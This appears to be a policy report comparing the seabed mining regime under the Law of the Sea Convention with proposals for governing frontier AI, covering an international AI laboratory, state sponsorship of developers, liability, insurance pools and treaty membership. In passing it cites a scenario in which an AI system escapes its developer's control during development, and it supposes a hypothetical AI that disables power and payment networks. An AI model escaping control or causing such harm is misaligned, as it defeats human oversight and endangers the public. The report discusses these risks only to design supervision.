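The main question for the inquiry is whether The Metals Company can use one subsidiary to mine outside the Convention while two others keep their contracts under it. Company law generally treats each subsidiary as a separate legal person. NORI and The Metals Company USA are formally linked only through their parent, so NORI can argue that it is not responsible for its sister company's actions.

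Judge Kittichaisaree, in a declaration that Antsygina quotes, suggested that the Chamber may have to consider "a misuse of the doctrine of separate legal personality" when it decides the merits. Misuse would be hard to prove, because having several subsidiaries is normal and lawful. The Authority would probably need evidence that the group had arranged its companies to evade NORI's and TOML's obligations.

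The Authority may not need to treat NORI and its sister company as one, because NORI could break its contract by its own actions. The third question is whether NORI gave its sister company exploration data. The Metals Company said that its American applications covered resources it had already measured, and for sites inside NORI's and TOML's areas, the measurements presumably came from exploration under their contracts. If NORI shared that data, the Authority could ask whether its contract allowed this. NORI's duty to follow the law also extends to its employees, agents and subcontractors, so it could matter whether the same people work for both companies. The Authority has not established any of these facts.

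If the Authority found a serious breach, it would have to decide whether to end the group's contracts. Center for Biological Diversity and Greenpeace's *Outside the Rules*, a briefing for Council members, calls for consequences that include ending contracts. The threat has some force because the contracts keep other members' contractors away from the sites. But ending them would not stop The Metals Company USA from mining with an American permit, and the Authority would lose its only legal power over the group. If it leaves the contracts in place, other contractors may conclude that they can also apply for American licences without risking their sites.

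Companies that never had a contract with the Authority do not face this risk. The NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore contrasts The Metals Company with Deep Sea Minerals Corp., a Canadian company using the American route without a sponsoring state. The Authority can at least ask Nauru and Tonga how they supervise their contractors, but it has no such state to ask about Deep Sea Minerals. On 4 December 2026, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant, the step before certification.

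## An international AI laboratory beside private developers: what the seabed design suggests

Researchers have proposed several kinds of international AI laboratory, but Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, knew of no international organisation developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The proposals differ most in how they would treat private developers. Some would exclude them, others would make them partners or suppliers, and others would leave them to compete.

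### Proposals for a multinational developer

The idea of a single developer without private rivals goes back to nuclear history. The American Baruch Plan, proposed after the Second World War, would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear fission and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear precedents to AI. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance.

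The closest AI equivalent is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, a 2023 proposal to let only one body develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) In the lecture slides *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Maas (2024) cites MAGIC as an example of a ban on running models above a certain size. Companies could still build smaller models.

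Another proposal would make private developers suppliers to an international body. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written partly by staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, outlined a Frontier AI Collaborative. Because frontier AI is so expensive to develop, the Collaborative would be a public-private partnership that could buy access to companies' models or pay companies to develop suitable ones. It would pass the technology on to countries that the market serves badly. One precedent is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of poor countries. More speculatively, states could offer membership as a reward for accepting stricter rules on AI.

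Many people call a jointly owned AI laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, attributes the idea's appeal to cost. Particle accelerators grew too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so European states paid for them together. The computing clusters that train AI are becoming expensive in the same way. But Belfield also points out that rival states can share CERN's physics because it has no significant military use. A CERN for AI would not by itself remove private developers, and Bostrom doubts that any version feasible today would be big enough to take a commanding lead over them.

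Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and Western companies, starting with a pilot project. Other buyers would already have ordered the current generation of AI chips by the time governments agreed on the pilot, so the partners would commit in advance to buying the next generation. They would train a model, judge the result and decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger cluster.

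If this went well, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and allied national projects. Chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, but governments would not ban outside projects. Companies that stayed outside could develop smaller models or build on the partnership's. The US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners. The partnership would exclude China because of the risk of espionage. Belfield ranks this plan above a purely private or national project for legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but below both for feasibility.

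Bostrom would do without a public operator. In his open global investment model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world can buy their shares. He suggests that the limit on a single country's shareholding might be 20 per cent, and that only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI might be able to buy shares with extra votes. The host government, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks that existing developers would resist this model less than a CERN for AI, and that it would not need massive public funding. In a preamble to the version posted on the web forum LessWrong in August 2025, he wrote that he was proposing the model so that people could compare it with other options, rather than out of very high conviction.

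*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for controlled sharing of computing power, algorithms and data with developing countries, and for AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agency backed by the United Nations, governments and companies, and lists private-sector resistance as one of ten challenges the agency would face.

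### The seabed regime in AI governance research

AI researchers looking for a precedent usually turn to nuclear history, which Hatz finds dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk. Maas mentions the seabed, but as a warning. He lists the Convention's mining provisions among cases in which international lawyers "jump the gun" on a technology, along with debates about a global weather-control regime and a treaty on the centre of the Earth.

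The opposite mistake is to wait too long. Maas explains this with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that nobody can predict early on what a technology will do, and that by the time its effects are clear, powerful interests make it hard to control. He adds that an AI regime's initial structure may be critical because states cannot always amend it easily later.

A treaty can also arrive in time and later become outdated. *International Law Does Not Compute*, an earlier article by Maas, describes how new technology changes legal situations directly, by making new behaviour possible, and indirectly, by shifting incentives or values. The title of Crootof's chapter on treaties and new technologies, *Jurisprudential space junk*, likens outdated treaties to debris in orbit.

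The history of the seabed regime supports both warnings. The production ceiling and fixed fees of 1982 were premature, and governments dropped them before anyone could use them. But the Authority, the common heritage principle and the reserved areas survived. This suggests agreeing on institutions early and setting numbers, such as fees and production limits, later. The Enterprise does not fit that advice well, because it was an institution that could not work without the numbers.

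### The Enterprise's supports in AI terms

None of the AI proposals above is based on the Enterprise, so the comparisons in this table are this report's own. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

| Support in 1982 | AI counterpart | What the 1994 terms would leave | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved areas | A share of each developer's computing power, or guaranteed access to its models | The share, but the developer has first refusal on any joint venture that uses it | Chips go out of date |
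| Technology transfer on request | Weights and training methods at a commercial price | Purchases on the open market or joint ventures, with cooperation from developers if those fail | Weights are easy to copy and impossible to recall |
| State loans and guarantees | Public funding for one complete frontier model | No duty to pay | Each generation costs more than the last |
| Production ceiling | A limit on capabilities or on computing power for training, with a share for the laboratory | No limit, but a ban on unfair subsidies | The limit would also be a safety measure |

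With its own share of a computing cluster, the laboratory could train whatever it liked, whereas access to a company's model would let it use only what the company had made, and the company could restrict that use. Ho and colleagues note that developers may already refuse deep access to protect proprietary information. A guarantee of access would therefore have to specify what the laboratory could see and change.

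*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* comes closest to the second and third rows. It cites the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as its precedent for sharing technology, and the Global Environment Facility as one of its precedents for funding. But it would give this support to developing countries, whereas the Convention gave most of its support to the Enterprise.

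The seabed analogy is weakest for production ceilings. Unlike the seabed ceiling, which shielded other producers from competition, a limit on AI training would mainly protect the public from dangerous systems. Governments might therefore keep it even if support for the laboratory faded. But reserving part of the permitted training for the laboratory could weaken the limit, because private developers could then dismiss the whole measure as protectionism.

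### Half a computing cluster

Suppose a regime modelled on Part XI licenses AI developers, and a company applies with a new cluster of 200,000 chips. The cluster cost $8 billion, including buildings and power.

Under the 1982 terms, the company divides the cluster into two halves of equal estimated value, and the regulator chooses one for the international laboratory. The laboratory gets 100,000 chips worth $4 billion. As with a nodule site, the company may know more about the two halves than the regulator does. If the chips in one half have slower connections, that half may be much worse for training a single large model, even though the two inventories look the same.

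This levy is far heavier than its seabed equivalent. A mining company that gave up half its site lost what it had spent surveying that half, but an AI company would lose chips it had bought. To keep 200,000 chips, it would have to buy 400,000 for $16 billion.

The laboratory could also demand the company's training methods and weights, and an arbitrator would settle any dispute over the price. If the laboratory's first model cost another $6 billion, member states would lend half of that without interest and guarantee loans for the other half. A state with a 10 per cent share would lend $300 million and guarantee another $300 million.

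Finally, members would cap the total computation used for training each year. If the cap were 1,000 units, with the first 200 reserved for the laboratory and no more than 300 for any private project, there would be room for two private projects of the maximum size and a smaller third one. With all this help, the laboratory could probably train a competitive model, provided that the company's government had joined the regime, but a government with several such companies would have strong reasons not to join.

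Under the 1994 terms, the company still sets aside 100,000 chips, but the laboratory has no loans, no right to demand the company's methods and no protected share of training. The laboratory is an office inside the regulator until the regime's council makes it independent. It must begin with a joint venture, and the company has the right of first refusal on any venture that uses those chips. If the laboratory does not apply to use the chips within 15 years, the company can apply to take them back, as long as it offers the laboratory a partnership. The 15 years do not start until the laboratory is independent.

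If the chips lose 30 per cent of their value every year, the laboratory's half would be worth about $670 million after five years and $19 million after 15. The reserved chips would be nearly worthless by the time the company could ask for them back, whereas reserved nodules can lie on the seabed for decades while governments argue.

Renting the idle half to the company would put it to use, but a laboratory bound by the Enterprise's rules could not collect the rent until it was independent. If the rules allowed it to, the laboratory would have an income but still no model of its own, and the set-aside would in effect be a tax.

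### Where the comparison breaks down

The concessions of 1994 were easy to make because there was no seabed mining industry, but there is already a large AI industry. Belfield wrote in 2024 that companies and investors were willing to put tens of billions of dollars into frontier AI, and that technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

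Frontier AI already earns revenue, which could help or harm an international laboratory. The laboratory could share in that revenue, so it would not have to wait decades for an income, as the Enterprise has had to. But AI companies and their governments have much more to lose than mining companies did. Belfield thinks no American government would want to damage the stock market by keeping companies from profiting from frontier AI. Terms like those of 1982 would therefore meet stronger opposition, and the country with the most to lose would probably refuse them at the outset, as the United States did with the Convention.

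The amount of computation used to train frontier AI models also grows quickly. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much to train GPT-4 in 2022 as it had for GPT-2 in 2019. A laboratory with a fixed allowance of computation that matched the frontier in 2019 would have been far behind three years later.

Falling costs partly make up for this. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, training that cost $1 billion would cost $100 million after two years and $10 million after four. A laboratory could accept being a few years behind if it wanted to give poorer countries useful AI, but not if it wanted to influence how the most powerful systems develop or to defend against them.

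Sharing AI technology is also more dangerous than sharing mining technology. A mining company that hands over its collector designs loses a commercial advantage but doesn't put the public at risk. A copy of a powerful AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon. Ho and colleagues warn that the Collaborative might be unable to spread the benefits of AI without also spreading dangerous technology. The systems best suited to protecting people from other AI may also be among the easiest to misuse, because developers would build them from highly capable general models.

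Bostrom also raises the problem of espionage in a laboratory with staff from around the world. Belfield suggests two ways to limit the danger. The partnership could keep the model's weights and let users reach the model over a network, or transfer the weights to licensed and inspected organisations in member countries, much as a central plant might supply low-enriched uranium to power stations. The first option is safer, but it leaves every user dependent on whoever runs the central system.

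In 1982, industrial states objected to compulsory technology transfer mostly to protect their companies. With AI, they could make the same objection on grounds of public safety, and it would often be reasonable. A duty to share weights would therefore be harder to defend than the Convention's duty to share mining equipment, even to governments that wanted the laboratory to succeed.

### A laboratory that depends on its competitors

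The Enterprise's history suggests an argument about any international operator that works beside private firms. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. States will bargain away an operator that depends on its competitors for assets and on reluctant governments for money.
2. An international AI laboratory beside private developers would be such an operator.
3. Its founders must therefore secure its assets at the start.

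The main evidence for the first premise is the 1994 Agreement, which removed most of the Enterprise's supports. In a brief for the United Nations University, Pecoraro and Shah (2026) say the Agreement significantly watered down provisions meant to ensure that developing states could take part in mining.

The Enterprise is only one case, though, and the lack of a mining industry is another explanation for what happened. Governments might have fought harder for an operator that was about to earn money.

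Other organisations have survived while depending on private companies or on their members. Gavi relies on drug companies for its vaccines, but it pays them, and they do not lose customers by supplying it. Intelsat, an intergovernmental body that built a global satellite network, relied on its members for capital. According to Bostrom, members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use, and they received a financial return. Although the Soviet Union set up a rival, Intelsat remained intergovernmental for decades before its members privatised it.

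The Enterprise lacked both advantages. Contractors had to help a competitor against their will, and governments had to fund it with no clear prospect of return. The first premise is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is plausible for an operator whose suppliers and funders both lose by helping it, provided "will" is weakened to "probably will".

Whether the second premise holds depends on the proposal:

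| Proposal | What it needs from private developers | What it needs from states |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Models, or access to them | Money, alongside development programmes |
| CERN for AI | Staff and know-how that companies also want | Massive public funding |
| Belfield's partnership | Expertise, investment and experience with large clusters | Part of the money, and help with land, energy and security |
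| MAGIC | An end to their own frontier work | Money, and a ban that all capable states enforce |
| Open global investment | Shares for outside investors | A promise not to seize the companies |

The Collaborative fits the premise best, although developers could earn money from it, as drug companies do from Gavi. Ho and colleagues recognise a similar weakness in another of their proposals, an AI Safety Project for joint research, which might struggle to get adequate access to companies' models. A CERN for AI would depend heavily on governments but could buy its own chips. Belfield's partnership would give companies a share of the profits, so they would have less reason to deny it resources. The premise does not apply to MAGIC, which would have no private rivals at the frontier, or to Bostrom's model, which has no international operator.

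Even a laboratory with its own money might have trouble getting chips, because private developers are the chip makers' largest customers. But governments have more influence over the chip supply than developing states had over mining technology. Belfield notes that essential parts of the supply chain are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Those countries could support an American project only if they were given a place in it. In theory they could also supply a project without the United States, though Belfield considers that a distant second best.

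Governments seem reluctant to create strong institutions. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds no political appetite for an AI body remotely as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an AI agency. However, Belfield cites a report that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, inspired by CERN. Governments may be more willing to pay for a laboratory they share with a few allies than for one that belongs to everyone.

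The treaty promised the Enterprise money and technology from the start, but the countries that would have had to provide most of both did not join. The system of reserved areas fared better. Pioneer investors had already set aside sites by 1994, and that year's Agreement kept the system. An international AI laboratory would likewise be safer if it already held its funds and chips than if a treaty promised them.

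But chips delivered at the start would soon be out of date, and the supply of each new generation would again depend on a promise. A large endowment would avoid this, but Belfield expected a leading cluster in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars, and it is hard to imagine reluctant governments paying that much in advance. His own plan instead lets the partners increase their investment step by step, which makes it easier for governments to join but also gives them a chance to leave before each new cluster.

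International bodies can also gain strength after they are founded. Maas notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, took about a decade to take on a leading role in non-proliferation and got much stronger verification powers only in 1997. An inspectorate can grow slowly because it does not compete with the facilities it inspects, but a laboratory would compete with private developers and could not catch up if it started small and waited 40 years for proper funding.

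If the purpose is mainly to share the profits of AI, founders could give an international body shares in private developers instead of a laboratory. Some seabed contractors have set a precedent by offering the Enterprise stakes in future mines. Bostrom mentions that a UN-controlled vehicle might ideally hold some of the shares in his model. Shares would not require anyone to hand over model weights, and they would keep their value as the frontier moved if the companies did well. But they would not give the body its own model or an independent source of expertise.

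Before it starts, a laboratory that has to keep up with private developers needs a renewable supply of computing power that its competitors cannot cut off, and funders who gain from its success. Belfield's partnership comes closest to having both, because its members include the countries that make the chips and the companies that expect to profit. But it secures them by leaving the final decisions to the United States and excluding China, so it would be an alliance's laboratory rather than an Enterprise acting for mankind as a whole.

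## Applying sponsoring-state duties to AI developers, and whether control would pass to states

In the seabed regime, sponsoring states answer for private contractors. They have sponsored contractors since 2001 without a working Enterprise, the regime's international operator. Governments could therefore adopt sponsorship for AI whether or not they built an international laboratory. If they did build one, they would still have to decide which government answers for the private developers working beside it.

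### A sponsor for every frontier developer

A treaty could forbid companies to train a frontier model unless a member state sponsors them. The sponsor would have to make the treaty's safety rules enforceable in its own law, inspect the developer and act on warnings. If the developer broke the rules and caused damage, the sponsor would owe compensation only if its own failure to meet these duties had caused the damage.

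The duties would have to begin well before a model went on sale. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system could escape its developer's control, or be stolen, during development. Companies may also use their most advanced systems internally for long periods. A sponsor that supervised only public releases would miss all of this. The Seabed Disputes Chamber avoided a similar gap in 2011 when it included dumping waste at sea in its definition of mining.

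Seabed contractors work outside any country's territory, so sponsorship gives them a supervising government they would otherwise lack. AI developers already work under some country's laws, and sponsorship would make that country answerable to other countries for how it applies those laws. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a duty of this kind, because human rights law requires them to address threats to life that start in their territory and cross borders. Part of the argument rests on a statement by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about environmental damage, so whether the duty extends to AI is open to dispute. A treaty could state the duty directly.

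Deciding how much supervision is enough would be harder. The Chamber held that due diligence becomes stricter as the risk grows, but the risk of an AI model is hard to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that small changes to test prompts can greatly change the results, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. A sponsor could follow accepted practice and still not know whether a court would find it diligent, which was Nauru's complaint about seabed mining.

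Two proposals would give states similar duties. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested an international organisation that would certify states, not companies. To qualify, a state might have to license developers, large training projects and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Member states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips.

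Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty covering AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Public AI safety institutes would test a model while a company was still developing it. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make the company pause. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory, whereas the seabed regime does not require the Enterprise to have a sponsoring state.

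| | Sponsorship adapted to AI | Certification of states | Conditional safety treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | Each developer, from a state | Each state, from an international organisation | Each large model, from public safety institutes |
| Who inspects | The sponsor | National regulators, or the organisation if a state asks | Public institutes for models; accredited private auditors could check security and management |
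| What a state faces if it fails | A claim for compensation, if its failure caused damage | Loss of certification and of access to members' markets | Responsibility for enforcement, but the proposed terms include no compensation |

Under the seabed regime, a state can sponsor a company before it has a law to control that company. Certification would correct this weakness. Sponsorship would give victims a claim against a negligent government, which the other two proposals do not. A treaty could combine certification and sponsorship by letting only certified states act as sponsors.

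### A developer that moves to a lenient state

A developer in a country with strict audits could register instead in a small country with no AI inspectors. Under the seabed model, the new sponsor would have the same duties as the old one but nobody qualified to carry them out.

Registration is a poor test of which state should be responsible for an AI developer, because a company can change it without moving its engineers or computers. The data-centre licences that Trager and colleagues describe would solve much of this problem. A licensed data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer, so the country hosting the computers would keep some control over the company wherever it registered.

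If the developer moved its computers too, other countries would have to rely on restricting its access to their markets. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration already checks whether foreign governments meet international safety standards, and can bar a country's airlines if its government does not. A developer shut out of several large markets would probably lose more than it saved by escaping audits.

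Certification could also help a small sponsor that wanted to supervise its developers properly. If the state asked, the international organisation would inspect developers on its behalf, and the state would impose any penalties. This would be more credible than the sponsorship agreement Nauru drafted, under which the mining company might have hired its own monitors.

The threat that developers will leave can weaken regulation even if none do. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman observes that most governments outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. A common minimum standard would ease that fear only with respect to the countries that adopted it.

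### A group with subsidiaries in several states

Suppose a group has its parent company in country A, a subsidiary in country B that trains models, and data centres in country C. If registration determines which state must sponsor the subsidiary, only B must do so. If economic control also counts, A must sponsor it too. C might have no duties under either test, although it could switch off the computers.

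Under seabed law, A and B would normally be jointly liable if both had failed in their duties. ITLOS noted an exception in paragraph 191 of the 2011 opinion. Under the exploration rules of the time, the state that controlled an applicant had to certify the applicant's financial viability, and the state was liable if it failed in that task. An AI treaty could copy this rule, because A is in the best position to examine the parent's accounts.

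Joint liability makes victims more likely to be paid, but it does not settle which government should stop a dangerous training run. A and B could each assume that the other was watching. Scholefield and colleagues note that safety institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own country, so A might have to trust B's results. The treaty could reduce the confusion by naming one lead sponsor for the whole group and obliging the others to assist it.

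The lead sponsor would need authority over more than individual models. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* for regulating companies rather than models, because developers now update models almost every week. The rules could then cover everything a company builds, including models for internal use, as well as its research and business practices. If the rules applied to a whole corporate group, the parent company could not avoid them by giving a risky project to the subsidiary with the weakest supervisor.

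A sponsoring state's responsibility must have a limit when unrelated companies build on a developer's work. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives wrong advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American company's is unsettled. The American company's sponsoring state could reasonably answer for how it supervised the model's training and testing, but not for every product that others built with the model.

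### A catastrophe beyond any developer's means

The third case is much harder. Suppose an AI system disables power and payment networks in several countries and causes $2 trillion of damage. The developer has broken the rules, but its assets and insurance cover only $100 billion. If the sponsoring state was diligent, it owes nothing and the victims bear the remaining $1.9 trillion. If it was negligent, and the victims can prove that its negligence caused the damage, it owes the $1.9 trillion, which few governments could pay.

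Liability is also supposed to make companies careful, but it does this badly when the possible damage far exceeds what a company owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines this problem, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a disaster would cause $2 trillion in damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but a developer that can lose only $100 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $150 million a year on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though this would prevent about 13 times as much expected damage. A company that expects a government rescue has even less reason to spend the money.

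Victims might also be unable to prove their case. Tran points out that AI systems are opaque and that many companies contribute to them, so the cause of harm is difficult to trace. To claim compensation from a sponsoring state, victims would also have to prove a causal link between its negligence and the disaster. Even a successful claim could not undo the loss if many people died.

Nuclear power raises the same difficulty. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but as Kierans and colleagues observe, it does not limit the harm.

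Prior approval would let governments act before any damage occurred, so intervention would not depend on proving who had caused a disaster. A developer would submit its training plan, undergo tests at set stages and stop if the regulator found the risk too high.

The seabed regime also requires approval before work begins, but its voting rule makes approval the default once experts have recommended a plan. For AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, it would be safer to make refusal the default, so that developers could not train past a checkpoint until the supervisor agreed. Approval would still be only as reliable as the tests behind it, and the UK's AI safety institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

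Pooled insurance would add money and another set of inspectors. Trout would require developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. He would not let a developer rely solely on an insurer it alone owned, because the risk would stay inside the company. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to demand audits and refuse cover to reckless members. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund his research.

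Such a pool could have several layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, as critical to the nuclear power industry's self-regulation. It also suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens, and a rule that spreads any remaining liability across the rest of the industry. If these layers raised the money available in the example from $100 billion to $400 billion, victims would still be $1.6 trillion short, so the inspections would matter more than the payouts for disasters on this scale.

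Insurance can make customers less careful, and critics whom Trout cites have found insurers that set prices too low to win business. A single mutual would not have to compete on price, but it would still have to set premiums for a disaster that had never happened. Governments could cover losses beyond the pool, as they often do for nuclear accidents. Tran asks what would justify using public money to underwrite private technology that does not clearly produce a public good.

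The pool would also have to exist before a disaster. The Chamber suggested a compensation fund for seabed mining in 2011, and the Authority still has none. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by requiring membership of the pool before approval of a training run.

### Would companies lose control to states?

Prior approval would give governments a power over AI companies that many of them do not have now. Some people conclude that any serious AI treaty must shift control from companies to states. The argument runs as follows:

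1. Treaties bind states, not companies.
2. States can comply with an AI treaty only by controlling the companies that develop AI.
3. Companies therefore lose control of AI to states.

The claim about treaties is broadly right, and it explains why the seabed regime needs sponsors. But a treaty can also give companies a direct relationship with an international body. Seabed contractors, for example, sign contracts with the Authority and can take it to court.

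The rest of the argument depends on what "control" means. If it means supervision, the argument works, because due diligence requires a state to supervise a company, but it shows only that companies would lose some of their freedom to take risks. If it means that governments would run AI development, the second premise is false, because a state can meet a sponsor's duties without owning a company or choosing its products.

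A treaty can also protect companies from their own governments. Annex III of the Convention bars member states from imposing conditions on a contractor that are inconsistent with Part XI. A similar clause in an AI treaty could stop a sponsor from demanding a copy of a model's weights in return for approval.

Control over seabed mining did not simply pass to states. Companies gained exclusive contracts, a choice of sponsor and the right to sue their regulator, a right NORI and TOML have used. The Enterprise lost its guaranteed funding and its claim on contractors' technology. But governments kept the most important decision, since no contractor can mine under the Convention until the Council approves its plan.

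A defender of the argument can reply that mining companies started with much less than AI companies have. A national licence gave a mining company little protection against foreign rivals, but a treaty could offer a title that far more countries had to respect. AI companies already have their models and computers. They do not need an exclusive site, because a rival can train a similar model without taking anything from them.

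| | Mining company | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What it had before a treaty | Survey data and equipment, but no secure site | Models, computers, staff and paying customers |
| What it could gain | An exclusive site and access to a court | Clearer rules, and access to members' markets and chips |
| What it could lose | Fees, and half of its surveyed site or a share in a future mine | Time, secrecy and the freedom to continue a risky project |

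The reply is right that an AI developer would give up more under the same duties and gain less in return, so the seabed companies' gains are weak evidence that AI companies would benefit. But it does not follow that a treaty would leave AI companies worse off overall. Governments can already regulate them, and could even seize them, without a treaty. If the alternative was several sets of unpredictable national rules, developers might prefer a common standard that also limited what governments could demand.

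Ball would leave more of the work to private bodies. Governments would authorise several of them to certify developers, and the certifiers would compete on matters such as cost and technical standards. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that traditional government regulation is unlikely to adapt fast enough, and that no system of governance will completely control AI development.

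A sponsoring state could use private certifiers as inspectors, but it could not rely on a voluntary scheme alone. The 2011 opinion requires laws and administrative measures, and a government could hardly show that it had been diligent about a developer that had declined to join the scheme. Ball's proposed protection from lawsuits also conflicts with a principle of nuclear liability that Kierans and colleagues want to apply to AI, under which operators remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operators' own security was inadequate.

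People who want stronger public control see a shift of power to states as a reason for a treaty. Chesterman argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. The machine learning models behind systems such as ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. In 2022, however, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked.

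The case for public control is strongest for catastrophic risks, because most of the victims would be outsiders who never agreed to the risk and whom nobody could fully compensate. It is much weaker for ordinary decisions about products and prices. More state control is also risky, because a government that treats a developer as a national champion may be reluctant to inspect it strictly. Under sponsorship, companies would still decide what to build, but if prior approval were required, governments would decide whether a dangerous training run could start or continue.

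### One powerful country outside the treaty

All of this applies only to developers whose governments join the treaty. The seabed regime has survived without the United States, partly because nobody has mined commercially and partly because an American permit covers a particular site. An AI system is not confined to one place, so a powerful model from a country outside the treaty could harm people in every member state, however well those states supervised their own developers.

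Suppose there are ten frontier developers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe if nobody supervises it and 0.2 per cent if a sponsoring state does. The total risk is about 10 per cent a year without a treaty and 2 per cent if all ten have sponsors. If six of the developers are in one country that refuses to join, the total is 6.8 per cent, so the treaty achieves only 40 per cent of the reduction possible with full membership. The reduction would be smaller still if more developers moved to that country, or if members relaxed their rules to compete with it.

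Trade restrictions work best when members control the largest markets and the supply of chips. A country with its own chips, models and customers would lose little by staying out, while members might lose access to the best systems. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

They suggest strengthening the pressure by making enforcement a condition of membership. A state that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate, so governments would not have to find the political will for each new punishment. But they warn that if one key state left, it could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the agreement.

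Scholefield and colleagues conclude that their treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. The seabed negotiations suggest that concessions may not be enough to bring in a reluctant power. Governments rewrote Part XI largely to meet American objections, but the United States still has not joined the convention.

A treaty with fewer members could still be useful. Trager and colleagues think a small group of states may have to start the scheme and admit others later. In the meantime, its members could license their data centres and set up an insurance pool for their own developers, but strict limits on training would be hard to sustain while a powerful rival ignored them.

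The Convention came into force with hardly any industrial states. Under an AI treaty, governments could instead delay the most costly duties until the countries that host most of the computing power for frontier AI had ratified it, though any one of them could then stop those duties from ever taking effect.
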